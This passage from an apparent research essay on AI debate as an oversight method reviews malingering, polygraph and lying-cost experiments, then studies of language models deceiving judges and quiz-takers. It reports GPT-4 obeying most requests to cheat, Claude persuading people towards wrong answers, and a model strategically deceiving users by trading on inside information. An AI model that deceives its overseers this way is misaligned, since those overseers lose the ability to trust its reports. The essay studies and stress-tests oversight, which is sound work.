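The instructed prisoners seem to have overacted. They all scored above the usual cut-off, and their average score was nearly twice that of the suspected malingerers. But this conclusion assumes that the suspects were faking, and the evidence for that is weak. The suspects had nothing obvious to gain from faking in an anonymous study. De Marchi and Balboni reply that once someone starts malingering, it becomes a habit. However, they chose the suspects partly for reporting few symptoms on the checklist, which would be odd for people who habitually exaggerate.

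Some of the suspects may have been honest. If 40% of them had faked as heavily as the instructed prisoners and the rest had answered like the healthy controls, their average would still have been 20.4. But only about half would have reached 14, and 77% did. A mixture of heavy fakers and honest people with real anxiety fits better. About 63% of that mixture would have reached 14, and with only 22 suspects the remaining difference could be chance. So the group's moderate scores don't show that real malingerers fake moderately. Some of the genuine patients may also have exaggerated, which would make the test look worse than it is.

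De Marchi and Balboni used diagnoses and the checklist because they distrusted the more common method, the Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS), which Lewis and colleagues had used to identify their fakers. The interviewer looks for signs such as absurd symptoms, unlikely combinations of symptoms, and complaints that don't match how the person behaves. SIRS scores correlate with scores on the SIMS and similar tests, so checking one of these tests against the interview is partly circular. De Marchi and Balboni also cite a meta-analysis in which the interview correctly classified 95% of honest people but only 49% of fakers.

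Suppose, using two invented figures, that a new test flags 90% of the fakers whom the interview catches and 40% of those it misses. A study that takes its known group from the interview will find a sensitivity of 90%, but the sensitivity for all fakers will be $0.49 \times 0.90 + 0.51 \times 0.40$, or about 65%, because the known group leaves out the subtle fakers. This could explain why real fakers were so easy to detect in the study by Lewis and colleagues but hard to detect in the Italian prisons, where no interviewer had selected them for being blatant.

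### Students who exaggerated more and were caught less

The average amount of exaggeration doesn't determine how many fakers a test will catch. In *Detection of malingering*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2013) tested a Chinese version of the SIRS interview's second edition on 40 students told to fake mental illness and 20 suspected malingerers at two forensic centers. Forensic experts had identified the suspects from interviews, personal histories and police information. The SIRS classified 17 of the 20 suspects (85%) as faking, but only 24 of the 40 students (60%). It cleared all the honest people in both parts of the study.

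The students nevertheless averaged higher than the suspects on six of the interview's eight main scales. On the scale for blatant symptoms, the students averaged 18.5 (standard deviation 6.4) and the suspects 13.8 (standard deviation 2.0). Some students evidently exaggerated too much, while others barely faked at all. The suspects were more alike, and nearly all of them exaggerated enough to be caught.

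The 25-point difference in sensitivity is about as large as chance could produce in groups this small. The paper also reports the students' sensitivity inconsistently, as 20% in the text but 24 of 40 (60%) in the table. If the text is right, the students were much harder to catch than the real fakers. Either way, the students who barely faked resemble the debaters who give up early, and an average over all the students hides them.

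Brennan (2004), in *Are we honestly studying malingering?*, compared simulated with suspected malingerers and concluded that the results overall support simulation designs. She also found that researchers didn't need to match the two groups by age and race. Brennan and Gouvier (2006) published a comparison of simulated and suspected malingerers under the same main title, *Are We Honestly Studying Malingering?*

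### Coaching and payment

In the tests they reviewed, Sollman and Berry found larger differences between fakers and honest patients when studies warned participants to fake believably. They call this result unexpected. If instructed fakers overact, such a warning should make them harder to detect. Perhaps people can't follow it without knowing how real patients perform.

More specific advice can change how people fake. The word-memory study told its student fakers that many brain-injured people get only about 40% to 60% of items right, and that too many errors would look like exaggeration. The students averaged between 57% and 78%, so they faked milder impairment than the instructions described. Expertise may also help fakers avoid detection. De Marchi and Balboni cite research in which the SIMS was less effective with psychology graduate students than with less educated fakers.

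How much coaching helps also depends on what the test measures. In *Detection of Feigned ADHD in College Students*, Sollman, Ranseen and Berry (2010) paid students and gave them information about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The students easily faked the disorder on symptom checklists, but tests of whether they were making a real effort were more promising for detecting the faking. Someone who has learned the symptoms can fill in a checklist convincingly, but to fake poor concentration or memory they also have to know how badly real patients perform.

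The effect of payment is harder to isolate, because researchers who pay fakers often coach them too. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* lists not paying its students as a limitation, since financial compensation affects how patients perform in clinics. The students did worse than patients on most of the tests, which again suggests overacting, but the study can't show whether payment would have made them more careful.

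Some real patients can win money in lawsuits by appearing ill. In the data that Rogers and colleagues pooled, patients in litigation scored only 0.44 standard deviations higher on the F scale than other patients. That gap could mean that about one litigant in five faked as heavily as the fakers in the meta-analysis, since $0.2 \times 2.21 = 0.44$, or that every litigant exaggerated a little. Rogers and colleagues left such comparisons out of their estimates for fakers because nobody knows which litigants were faking.

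### Mock crimes and the polygraph

Polygraph researchers face the same choice between studying instructed lies and real ones. In a mock-crime experiment, they tell some participants to steal something, such as money from an office, and then deny it while a polygraph records their breathing, sweating and blood pressure. Field studies use suspects in real investigations, who have far more to lose.

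The National Research Council's 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* found a median area under the curve of 0.86 in 50 laboratory studies and 0.89 in seven field studies. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that polygraphs detect real criminals about as well as pretend ones.

But field studies often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and examiners usually press for a confession after a suspect fails the test. Suppose 80 of 100 guilty suspects fail and half of those 80 confess, while the 20 who pass go home without confessing. Researchers who count only confirmed cases will have 40 guilty suspects, all of whom failed, and will conclude that the polygraph detects every liar, although it missed one in five. The council concluded that accuracy in the field was almost certainly lower than the studies indicated. The close agreement between laboratory and field results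 is therefore poor evidence that mock criminals are good substitutes for real ones.

### Overacting in a debate

Malingering research suggests that an instructed adversary might also be easy to catch because it overdoes the deception. The Italian prisoners who were told to fake exaggerated too much, so conscience or lack of effort probably wasn't holding them back. A debater told to mislead might likewise tell a bold lie where a quiet omission would have worked better, because the experimenters asked for lies. Judges' accuracy would then be too high even if the debater had no honesty left, and urging it to lie harder could make this worse.

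In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the interview caught fewer of the students than of the suspected malingerers. It would therefore be wrong to adjust the results of every oversight experiment downwards on the assumption that real deceivers are harder to catch. To measure the difference between real and instructed deceivers, researchers need some real deceivers identified independently of the test. A few AI experiments now try to identify deceptive models this way. The debate studies had no independently identified deceivers, so their results can't show whether someone who chose to deceive the judge would have done better or worse than someone told to.

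## What people do when lying pays

Economists can measure how often people lie without finding out who lied. Suppose researchers ask people to toss a coin in private and pay $5 to anyone who reports heads. The researchers can't check any single report, but they know that about half of the tosses came up tails. If 65% of the group report heads, roughly 15% of the group saw tails and lied. Only the half who saw tails had anything to gain from lying, so the lying rate among them is

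$$\frac{0.65-0.50}{0.50}=0.30.$$

This estimate assumes that nobody who saw heads reported tails. It is also imprecise for small groups. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 49%.

The other 70% of those who saw tails gave up $5 they could have taken without risk. Economists explain this with a lying cost, the loss a person feels from lying, apart from any penalty for being caught. A person who still feels some of this cost when ordered to deceive has residual honesty.

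### Dice that nobody else sees

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, had students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the number. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the students could keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so even someone looking at the die couldn't have caught a liar. Among 389 first-time participants, 35% reported a five and 6.4% a six. If everyone had been honest, each figure would have been about 16.7%.

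Honest students would report a six one time in six, so the 6.4% rate of reported sixes implies that about 39% of the students were honest. Someone who cared only about money would always report a five, and the surplus of fives implies that at most 22% did this. Others lied without claiming the maximum, since 27% reported a four, more than the one in six expected from honest reports.

An equal dislike of all lies, big or small, can't explain those fours, because anyone who lies might as well claim five francs. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that some students were disguising their lies. When they asked 41 other people to guess what the students had reported, 25 didn't expect too many fours, so a four would have looked innocent to them. But the students reported similar numbers when they returned their unclaimed coins in anonymous sealed envelopes, which suggests that some wanted to look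 honest to themselves. Some may also have claimed four out of modesty, since five of 34 people took less than the maximum when the researchers let them choose a payment without rolling a die.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with over 44,000 people in 47 countries. It put the reports on a scale where 0 is the average payment to honest people and 1 is the most a liar could claim. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a fair coin, the score equals the lying rate, and 0.234 corresponds to about 62% of people reporting the winning side. The students in Zurich were well above average, at about 0.41.

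Abeler and colleagues then ran their own experiments to find out why people hold back. Participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the share of winning draws from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying wouldn't produce this rise on its own, because the lie is the same in both cases. But a reported win looks less suspicious when most people win. Participants also lied less when the researchers could check the true draw on a computer. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

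### Larger rewards and the fear of exposure

Higher pay hardly changes these results. Across the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined, the potential gain varied 500-fold, up to $50, and an extra dollar moved the average report by at most 0.005 in either direction. It would be odd if this meant that nobody has a price. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, suspected that larger rewards also make people more afraid of being found out. In their model, a person lies when

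$$g > c + f,$$

where $g$ is the money gained by lying, $c$ is the lying cost and $f$ is the fear of exposure. If $g$ and $f$ rise together, paying more may change nothing.

They tested this with two games. In the ordinary game, people rolled a die in private and won a prize if they reported a five. In the "mind game", people thought of a number before rolling and won if they reported a match. Nobody can see what number someone thought of, so even a hidden camera couldn't expose a lie. An honest person wins one time in six in both games, so a winning share $r$ implies a lying rate of $(r-\tfrac16)/\tfrac56$.

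| Prize | Reported a win, ordinary game | Estimated lying rate | Reported a win, mind game | Estimated lying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 10% | 32% | 18% |
| $5 | 29% | 15% | 47% | 36% |
| $20 | 33% | 20% | 41% | 29% |
| $50 | 23% | 8% | 49% | 39% |

Each percentage comes from 75 people, so the lying rates are uncertain by 11 to 14 points. The upward trend in the mind game is still statistically significant, while the ordinary game shows no trend. Kajackaite and Gneezy think that a $50 prize may make cheating look criminal, or make people suspect that the researchers have a way to check. The mind game may also make self-deception easier, since a player can half believe that she was thinking of a four all along, but that wouldn't explain why lying increased with the prize.

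Even when exposure was impossible and the lie paid $50, about 60% of the people who could gain by lying told the truth. This is strong evidence that many people stay honest when lying pays, at least in a laboratory. Fear of exposure explains some of the honesty in the ordinary game, but it should matter much less to people instructed to lie, because the researchers asked them to lie and already know they are doing it.

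It isn't clear how far people stay this honest with experience. In the data that Abeler and colleagues combined, people who reported repeatedly, up to 50 times, claimed less than people who reported once. But Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi compared 111 people's reports in separate sessions and found that the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. Perhaps some of them had worried about a hidden check and stopped worrying when nothing happened.

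### Lies that somebody acts on

Die-rolling tasks leave out an important part of a debate, a second person who believes the lie and acts on it. Economists study this with sender–receiver games, in which an informed player advises an uninformed one. *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) introduced a game in which the sender knows which of two options pays the receiver more and sends a message that may be true or false. The receiver then chooses an option, which determines what both players earn.

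Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, summarize Gneezy's results as showing that people deceived mainly when they gained a lot or the other person lost little. A fixed aversion to lying can't account for this, because it would be the same whatever the other person lost. Battigalli and colleagues propose guilt as the explanation. Economists usually model guilt as the discomfort of letting down someone's expectations. On that model, liars would feel little guilt in a study like Michael and colleagues', where judges were on their guard and lost no money when a lie worked.

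Private reports are much less sensitive to harm. When money that a Zurich student didn't claim went to another student, the reports barely changed. Kajackaite and Gneezy ran a version of the mind game in which claiming a win took the prize from somebody else, and people lied about as often as before. The difference may be that Gneezy's sender has to tell the lie to the person it hurts, as a debater does, whereas the student who lost money in Zurich never heard the lie.

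Being watched also seems to matter less in Gneezy's game. *Dishonesty under scrutiny* (Van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) added an observer who gained whenever the sender did. Revealing the sender's identity to this observer did not affect lying, nor did letting the observer expose the lie to the receiver. But an observer who profits from a lie is a lenient audience, and researchers who hope to see good deception may be lenient too.

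### Exaggeration and overcommunication

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender who always wants the receiver to think more highly of something than the facts justify. The sender lies when the gain exceeds the lying cost. Suppose a seller knows a car's quality on a scale from 1 to 10. If no seller minded lying, they would all claim 10 and the buyer would learn nothing from the claim. A seller who dislikes lying exaggerates only until adding another point isn't worth the discomfort.

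Suppose this happens after two points. A buyer who understands the sellers can then subtract two from any claim below 10 to find the car's true quality, but cars of quality 8, 9 and 10 all get a claim of 10. In Kartik's model, some senders always share the highest claims in this way, however high the lying cost is. The lying cost determines how much senders exaggerate and how much the receiver learns. The model also does fairly well with real people. In an experiment by De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could talk for free or destroy some of their own money to seem credible, and a version of the model with lying costs fitted the results best.

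Experimenters often find that senders reveal more of the truth than self-interest predicts, a pattern they call overcommunication. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders revealed less when their interests diverged further from the receivers', as theory predicts, but that their messages were still more informative than predicted.

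Overcommunication can make receivers look better at detecting lies than they are. Suppose half of all advisers gain when the receiver is right and half gain when the receiver is wrong, as in a consultancy, and the receiver can't tell which kind is speaking. If the opposed advisers always lie, half of all advice is true and following it is no better than guessing. If 30% of them can't bring themselves to lie, 65% of all advice is true, and a receiver who believes everything will be right 65% of the time. The receiver would lose those 15 points against advisers who don't mind lying.

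The effect could be smaller in practice. Cai and Wang found that senders and receivers earned, on average, almost exactly what theory predicts, so the extra truth in the messages didn't raise receivers' earnings much.

Overcommunication also need not come from honesty. A sender without scruples may tell the truth because it is the obvious thing to say, or exaggerate only a little because they expect to be believed and don't consider that the receiver will discount the claim. Practice should help distinguish inexperience from honesty, since people learn strategy faster than they lose their scruples. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders competed to influence one receiver. The senders overcommunicated at first, but exaggerated more and more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. Some of their apparent honesty was therefore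 probably inexperience, and debaters who take part only a few times may be inexperienced in the same way.

### Experts paid to disagree

Among economics experiments, those on expert testimony most closely resemble debate. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, gave people maths problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each problem had two possible answers, and people had 60 seconds to choose. These "jurors" gained 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. For each problem, the researchers picked two participants at random as experts and showed them the right answer.

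One expert gained 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every juror who didn't. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Each expert then announced one of the two answers and was free to lie. The jurors knew that the experts had opposite interests but not which expert wanted them to answer correctly, so the researchers predicted that the jurors would ignore both.

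Jurors who heard the experts did better than people who worked alone. This is weak evidence for adversarial testimony, because the benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth. Jurors assumed that experts who agreed were right, and they usually were. But the experts could agree on the right answer only if the one who profited from jurors' mistakes chose to give it.

As an invented example, suppose that jurors get 60% of the problems right on their own and that the opposed expert tells the truth 30% of the time. If the jurors are always right when the experts agree and get no help when they disagree, their accuracy will be $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6$, or 72%. If the opposed expert always lied, it would be 60%. The whole improvement would be a false pass, because it depends on the adversary sometimes telling the truth.

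The results were more encouraging for debate in a version where the experts could give up to three reasons each and respond to each other, and the jurors read the transcript. The jurors always received conflicting recommendations, so they couldn't rely on agreement, but they still improved more than when the experts only announced answers. Boudreau and McCubbins attribute this to the reasons, because the exchange didn't make the experts more truthful.

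I think this is fairly good evidence that arguments can help against someone defending the wrong answer, but the liars were at a disadvantage. The researchers had chosen them at random, not for their skill, and many jurors could check a step in a short maths problem themselves, whereas a judge who has never seen the story under debate can't check claims about it. Jurors who know less may also gain less from the arguments. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), Boudreau and McCubbins found that competing testimony alone didn't bring unsophisticated jurors up to the level of sophisticated ones.

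Fines for lying often made the experts more truthful, and small fines could work as well as large ones. The effect of small fines is surprising in purely financial terms. An opposed expert gains 50 cents for each juror they mislead and loses 50 cents for each one they don't, so misleading a juror is worth a dollar. A $1 fine should deter only experts who expect to mislead at most one of the eleven or so jurors. Perhaps the experts did expect to mislead that few. But announcing a fine also signals that lying is wrong, which could deter people more than the loss of a dollar would.

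Adding an opponent doesn't always improve decisions. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari made misreporting costly and compared one sender with two equally informed senders who had opposing interests. The people who received the advice decided no better with two senders than with one.

### From permission to orders

Nobody in these experiments was ordered to lie, but some experiments allowed it more openly than others, which may matter a lot. In the ordinary die game, participants are asked to report the number that came up, with no mention of lying. In Gneezy's game, the sender chooses between a true and a false message. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that this difference is one reason why higher pay increases lying in Gneezy's game but not in ordinary die games.

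In a 2013 experiment by Gibson and colleagues, participants played chief executives reporting their company's earnings. The researchers told them that a false report was legal. Lying rose from 18% to 79% as it became more profitable, although the largest possible gain was only 1.20 Swiss francs. In the mind game, the lying rate for a similar sum was about 18%. This difference can't be attributed to permission alone, because the business setting and the repeated decisions may also have encouraged lying.

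An order to lie might make people even less reluctant to do it, since they can hold the researchers responsible. It should also remove most of their fear of exposure and much of their wish to be seen as honest, because nobody thinks less of a debater for defending an assigned answer. But the reward for lying may fall at the same time. Suppose someone would normally lie only for more than $20, and an order lowers this threshold to $2. If all she can gain from one more lie is a slightly better place on a leaderboard, which she values at $1, she still won't tell it. A bonus like the one Parrish and colleagues paid their writers could change her mind.

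The share of instructed debaters who hold back could therefore be far lower than the mind game's figure of about 60%. Studies of people paid to carry out someone else's dishonest instructions come closer to measuring it. The die games are more useful for showing what holding back might look like. A debater can obey the order and still choose the milder lie each time, much as some of the students in Zurich claimed four francs when they could have claimed five.

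## People and language models given the same task of deceiving

Die-rolling also lets researchers compare people's obedience to dishonest instructions with a machine's. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave the same instructions to people and to language models in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Reporting a six takes no more skill than reporting a three, so a person who cheated less than the model was less willing to cheat.

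### Who carries out an instruction to cheat

The researchers had 390 people write instructions, in their own words, for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them. The writers would earn one cent for each point reported, up to 60 cents for ten sixes. Some asked for honest reports and others for as much money as possible. One wrote "please cheat for the maximum", according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study.

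Another 975 people then acted as agents. Each was given four sets of instructions, and GPT-4 was given the same ones. For one set picked at random, the human agents earned 5 cents for every roll they reported the way its writer wanted. They earned nothing from the lie itself. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so an agent asked to report ten sixes could earn 50 cents by obeying and 10 cents by reporting honestly. Since each set had a one-in-four chance of counting, refusing to cheat cost about 10 cents on average.

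In a study by Köbis and colleagues, human agents fully obeyed 42% of the requests for maximum cheating, while GPT-4 obeyed 93%. About half of the human agents refused. The difference remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and gave machines the instructions written for people. They attribute it to a moral cost of cheating that people feel and machines don't, similar to the lying cost in economic models.

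A second experiment replaced the dice with taxes. The writers had earned money by sorting numbers, and 35% of whatever income they declared went to the Red Cross. The agents decided how much to declare. This is how they responded when the writer wanted to declare nothing:

| Agent's report | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
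| Declared none of it | 26% | 61% |

Here the models refused outright as often as people did. Unlike the models, people who cheated usually cheated only partly, as some of the students in Zurich did. Some of these people may have been unsure what the writer of the instruction wanted. They earned up to a dollar for getting close to the intended amount, so a middling figure was a sensible guess when the instruction was vague.

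Partial obedience is the more relevant result for debate, because a debater who dislikes lying can't switch to the right answer and can only defend the wrong one less effectively. People didn't fully obey 58% of the requests to cheat the maximum amount. On the assumptions least favourable to debate, its lead over consultancy would disappear if about 38% of dishonest debaters held back, which is well below that 58%.

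But that rate probably doesn't carry over to debates. The request to cheat came from another participant, not from the experimenter, and in the tax game the loser was a charity that hadn't agreed to play, whereas everyone in a debate study has agreed to the deception. Still, the experiments show that many people will give up a little money to avoid following a dishonest instruction, even when someone else gets the proceeds.

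### Paid persuaders in a quiz

Willingness to lie is a poor guide to skill at lying. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how lies affected the people who heard them. Quiz-takers answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either a person or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz-taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the assigned answer.

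The quiz-takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The group that worked alone had 180 quiz-takers, and each of the other groups had about 354.

| Condition | Right answers | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% | 2.36 |
| Person steering towards the right answer | 78.0% | 3.55 |
| Claude steering towards the right answer | 82.4% | 4.68 |
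| Person steering towards the wrong answer | 62.4% | 1.66 |
| Claude steering towards the wrong answer | 55.1% | 1.23 |

Claude was better than people at persuading quiz-takers, by 4.4 percentage points when it told the truth and 7.3 when it lied. Quiz-takers working alone were already right 70% of the time, so honest persuaders could raise accuracy by at most 30 points, while liars could lower it by up to 70. Liu, Salvi and colleagues point out that this could make persuaders' effects look larger when they lie, so Claude's larger lead in lying doesn't necessarily mean that scruples held the human liars back.

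The last column of the table partly corrects for this. When both persuaders were honest, quiz-takers gave 1.32 times as many right answers per wrong answer with Claude as with a person. When both were lying, quiz-takers gave 1.35 times as many with a person as with Claude. People therefore trailed Claude by almost the same factor whether they were honest or lying, as we would expect if they were simply less persuasive. If reluctance to lie had held them back, they should have trailed by more when they lied.

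This is only weak evidence against scruples. Sampling error alone means the true factor for lying could be about a third larger than the one for honest advice. The study's other measure, how often quiz-takers chose the answer the persuader was assigned, gives factors of 1.36 for honest advice and 1.54 for lies. That difference points slightly towards scruples, but it could easily be due to chance.

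In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, again had about the same advantage in both roles over the human persuaders from the first experiment. The same calculation gives factors of 1.29 for honest advice and 1.35 for lies. DeepSeek's lead was statistically significant only when it lied, which shows how easily the starting point can mislead.

Low effort may explain much of the human persuaders' disadvantage. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Claude also used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and quiz-takers more often went along with persuaders who used them. People may have avoided such words because of scruples about lying, but if they also avoided them when defending correct answers, the difference would be a matter of style.

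Claude was a better liar than people on average, but its advantage shrank during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead of people in getting quiz-takers to choose the assigned answer, and this lead shrank by about one point with each question, mainly when Claude was lying. Failed lies damaged Claude's credibility more than people's. When a quiz-taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's efforts, Claude's later success rate fell from 73% to 61%, while the same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

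### When persuasion needs no lies

Comparisons in which nobody has to lie can show how much of a model's advantage is skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked persuaders to win support for ten British policy proposals in a text chat. The task involved advocacy rather than deception, since a policy proposal isn't right or wrong in the way a quiz answer is. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

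The debaters moved listeners' support by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with listeners who had chatted about something unrelated. The models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual human persuader was clearly better than the models.

In another experiment that didn't require deception, listeners were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised donations by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21 pence.

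The models lost their advantage over debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down and coached some of the debaters. Debaters had written about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the models had written almost 300 in less than a second. The researchers then limited the models to roughly human message length and speed. They also had 43 of the debaters spend eight hours studying how the models had beaten them, with a tool that showed what a model would have said at any point in their old conversations. The slowed models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, to within about 1.7 points either way.

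Claude lied better than the people in the quiz, but it also wrote five times as much, so the result doesn't show that the people held back. A reluctance to lie can't explain an advantage that appears even when nobody is told to lie and disappears when both sides write at the same speed.

It's less clear how volume persuades. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more listeners changed their minds, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. But the slowed models were only as persuasive as the coached debaters, even though they made about 12 such claims in a conversation and the debaters made perhaps 4 or 5. The debaters must have made up for making fewer claims, for example by choosing better ones.

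Scruples could also lead people to make fewer claims, because they want to be sure of each one first. This care brought little reward in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. So even in a task that doesn't call for lying, someone indifferent to accuracy might have an advantage that looks like fluency.

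*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive than people in some studies but not in others, and that differences in context explain much of this variation. The debates at New York University limited the length of each speech and gave debaters time to write it, which removes much of the advantage that the models had in Hackenburg and colleagues' chats. In practice, an AI system might not face such limits, and its supervisor might have to check dozens of claims at once.

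### Human judges and model adversaries

Two studies have tested debate and consultancy with human judges and language models as the experts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the same collection of stories as the New York University studies. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time but far behind today's. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

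*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two methods on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The researchers chose this topic partly because they could find judges with strong and differing opinions on it.

It is tempting to put Khan and colleagues' figures next to those for human experts. Judges were right in 88% of debates between models and 84% of debates between people, and in 78% and 74% of consultancies. On this reading the models were slightly worse liars than people. But several other differences could explain gaps of four points:

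- Khan and colleagues used only questions that earlier readers had rated unambiguous. Some of Michael and colleagues' questions were ambiguous or wrongly marked.
- They trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations.
- Their sessions always ran for three rounds, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges could stop whenever they liked and sometimes stopped too early.

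Judges' accuracy across all consultancies also doesn't show how well the dishonest consultants did. Half of Khan and colleagues' consultants defended the right answer, so an overall accuracy of 78% could mean that judges were right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 66% with dishonest ones, or 78% of the time with both. The models would be much better liars in the first case than in the second.

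Results from the COVID-19 study are even harder to compare with those for human experts. A judge who has never seen a science fiction story usually starts near even odds, but someone judging a claim about a vaccine may already hold a firm opinion, possibly a wrong one. A liar could then win with little skill by agreeing with the judge, and an honest expert could fail to change the judge's mind despite having much better evidence.

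Comparisons within each study are more reliable. Debate beat consultancy by ten points with both human experts and GPT-4-Turbo. Residual honesty in people can't have caused the gap with GPT-4-Turbo, but the honesty that developers train into models might have contributed to it.

### Models hold back too

The models in these experiments had some scruples about deceiving, which makes them a less useful standard for measuring people than a model with none. In the tax game, they refused to cheat about a third of the time. In the die game, when the writer's instructions included an added sentence forbidding misreporting "under any circumstances", all four models that Köbis and colleagues tested usually responded honestly. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more or less obedient. GPT-4's poor performance as a dishonest consultant in Michael and colleagues' study may also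 be partly due to its training.

This complicates the result of the quiz experiment. If scruples made people's lies a fifth less effective, and honesty training did the same to Claude's, people would still trail Claude by the same factor in both roles, just as they would if neither had held back. The nearly equal factors therefore suggest only that lying handicapped people and Claude about equally. Claude obeyed almost every request for maximum cheating in the die game, where Köbis and colleagues used the same version of the model. However, a model willing to report ten sixes may still write a weaker argument for a false answer than it could.

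Khan and colleagues reduced the chance of a model submitting a half-hearted argument by selecting from several drafts. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the researchers had a model select the one most likely to persuade a judge. A human debater usually writes only one. If each draft independently had a 30% chance of being half-hearted, all 16 would be half-hearted only about once in 230 million arguments. But selection can't remove a reluctance that affects every draft. If the model never invents events, for example, none of the 16 drafts will contain an invented event.

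In tests where another language model acted as the judge, choosing among more drafts also helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the judge became less accurate. One possible explanation is that a single draft is often less deceptive than the model could make it. Another is that there are more ways to mislead than to tell the truth, as Parrish and colleagues' raters suggested, so more drafts would turn up better lies.

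In debates, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that telling the truth is easier than lying in a debate. But training a model to be honest might also cause it to improve more at defending right answers, so a debater without that training could show a smaller advantage for the truth.

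Some models deceive without being told to. Köbis and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, in which a model pursuing profit traded on inside information on its own. A model like that chooses when to lie, whereas the quiz and the debates assigned lies at random.

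## How to strengthen human adversaries and measure what they hold back

Barnes and colleagues planned to hold more physics debates, with harder questions, once the debates stopped failing. They would also ask people inside and outside the team to attack the rules, and perhaps offer a bounty for beating them. They hoped to end with either a format that withstood the "most devious dishonest debating strategies" anyone could find, or a clear reason why debate fails on some kinds of question. Even if a format survived, they might still have been unsure whether it would work with debaters of superhuman skill.

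Michael and colleagues similarly call for "more optimization pressure on debaters". If a winning lie exists, a dishonest debater under enough pressure should find it. They suspect this may be practical only once AI systems can debate well, but researchers could still push human debaters much harder than the debate studies did.

### Recruiting, training and paying better liars

The researchers who debated in Michael and colleagues' study may have lied as skillfully as anyone, but someone who hopes debate will work is an odd choice to try to break it. In August 2020, Barnes appealed online for outsiders who understood physics, were very good at argument and deception, and believed that some dishonest strategy should win. Such people have no stake in the method's success, but they may win by exploiting gaps in the rules that have nothing to do with debate. Barnes therefore also wanted them to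 help work out the rules, which again relies on some good faith.

Researchers can select for skill by holding trial sessions and keeping the best liars. This takes time, and some liars may do well in the trials by luck. A liar who deceives 40% of judges on average will deceive at least five out of eight about 17% of the time, so researchers should estimate judges' accuracy only from sessions held after the trials.

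Practice matters because inexperienced deceivers can look honest. Barnes offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months. She offered the liars no pay at first, though she asked whether pay or prizes would attract more of them. If only the honest side trains, it may win because of the training. If only the liars train, the experiment measures how well they do before judges and opponents have adapted. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every session to get close to an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy. That requires everyone to practise, which makes the study longer and more expensive.

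Anonymity should help if liars hold back out of consideration for colleagues or to protect their own reputations. In that study, a liar knew that the judge could find out afterwards who had lied. Researchers could prevent this by using permanent pseudonyms. The effect may be small, since revealing the sender's identity to an observer made no difference to lying in Van de Ven and Villeval's experiment. Anonymous participants may also feel freer to do careless work.

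A bonus for successful deception addresses low effort and perhaps scruples about lying. It should depend on the judge's final choice, because the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used discourages bold lies. Honest experts need a bonus too, or only the liars will have a reason to try harder. The cost is fairly minor. If 40% of lies succeed, a $20 bonus adds $8 to the cost of the average dishonest session.

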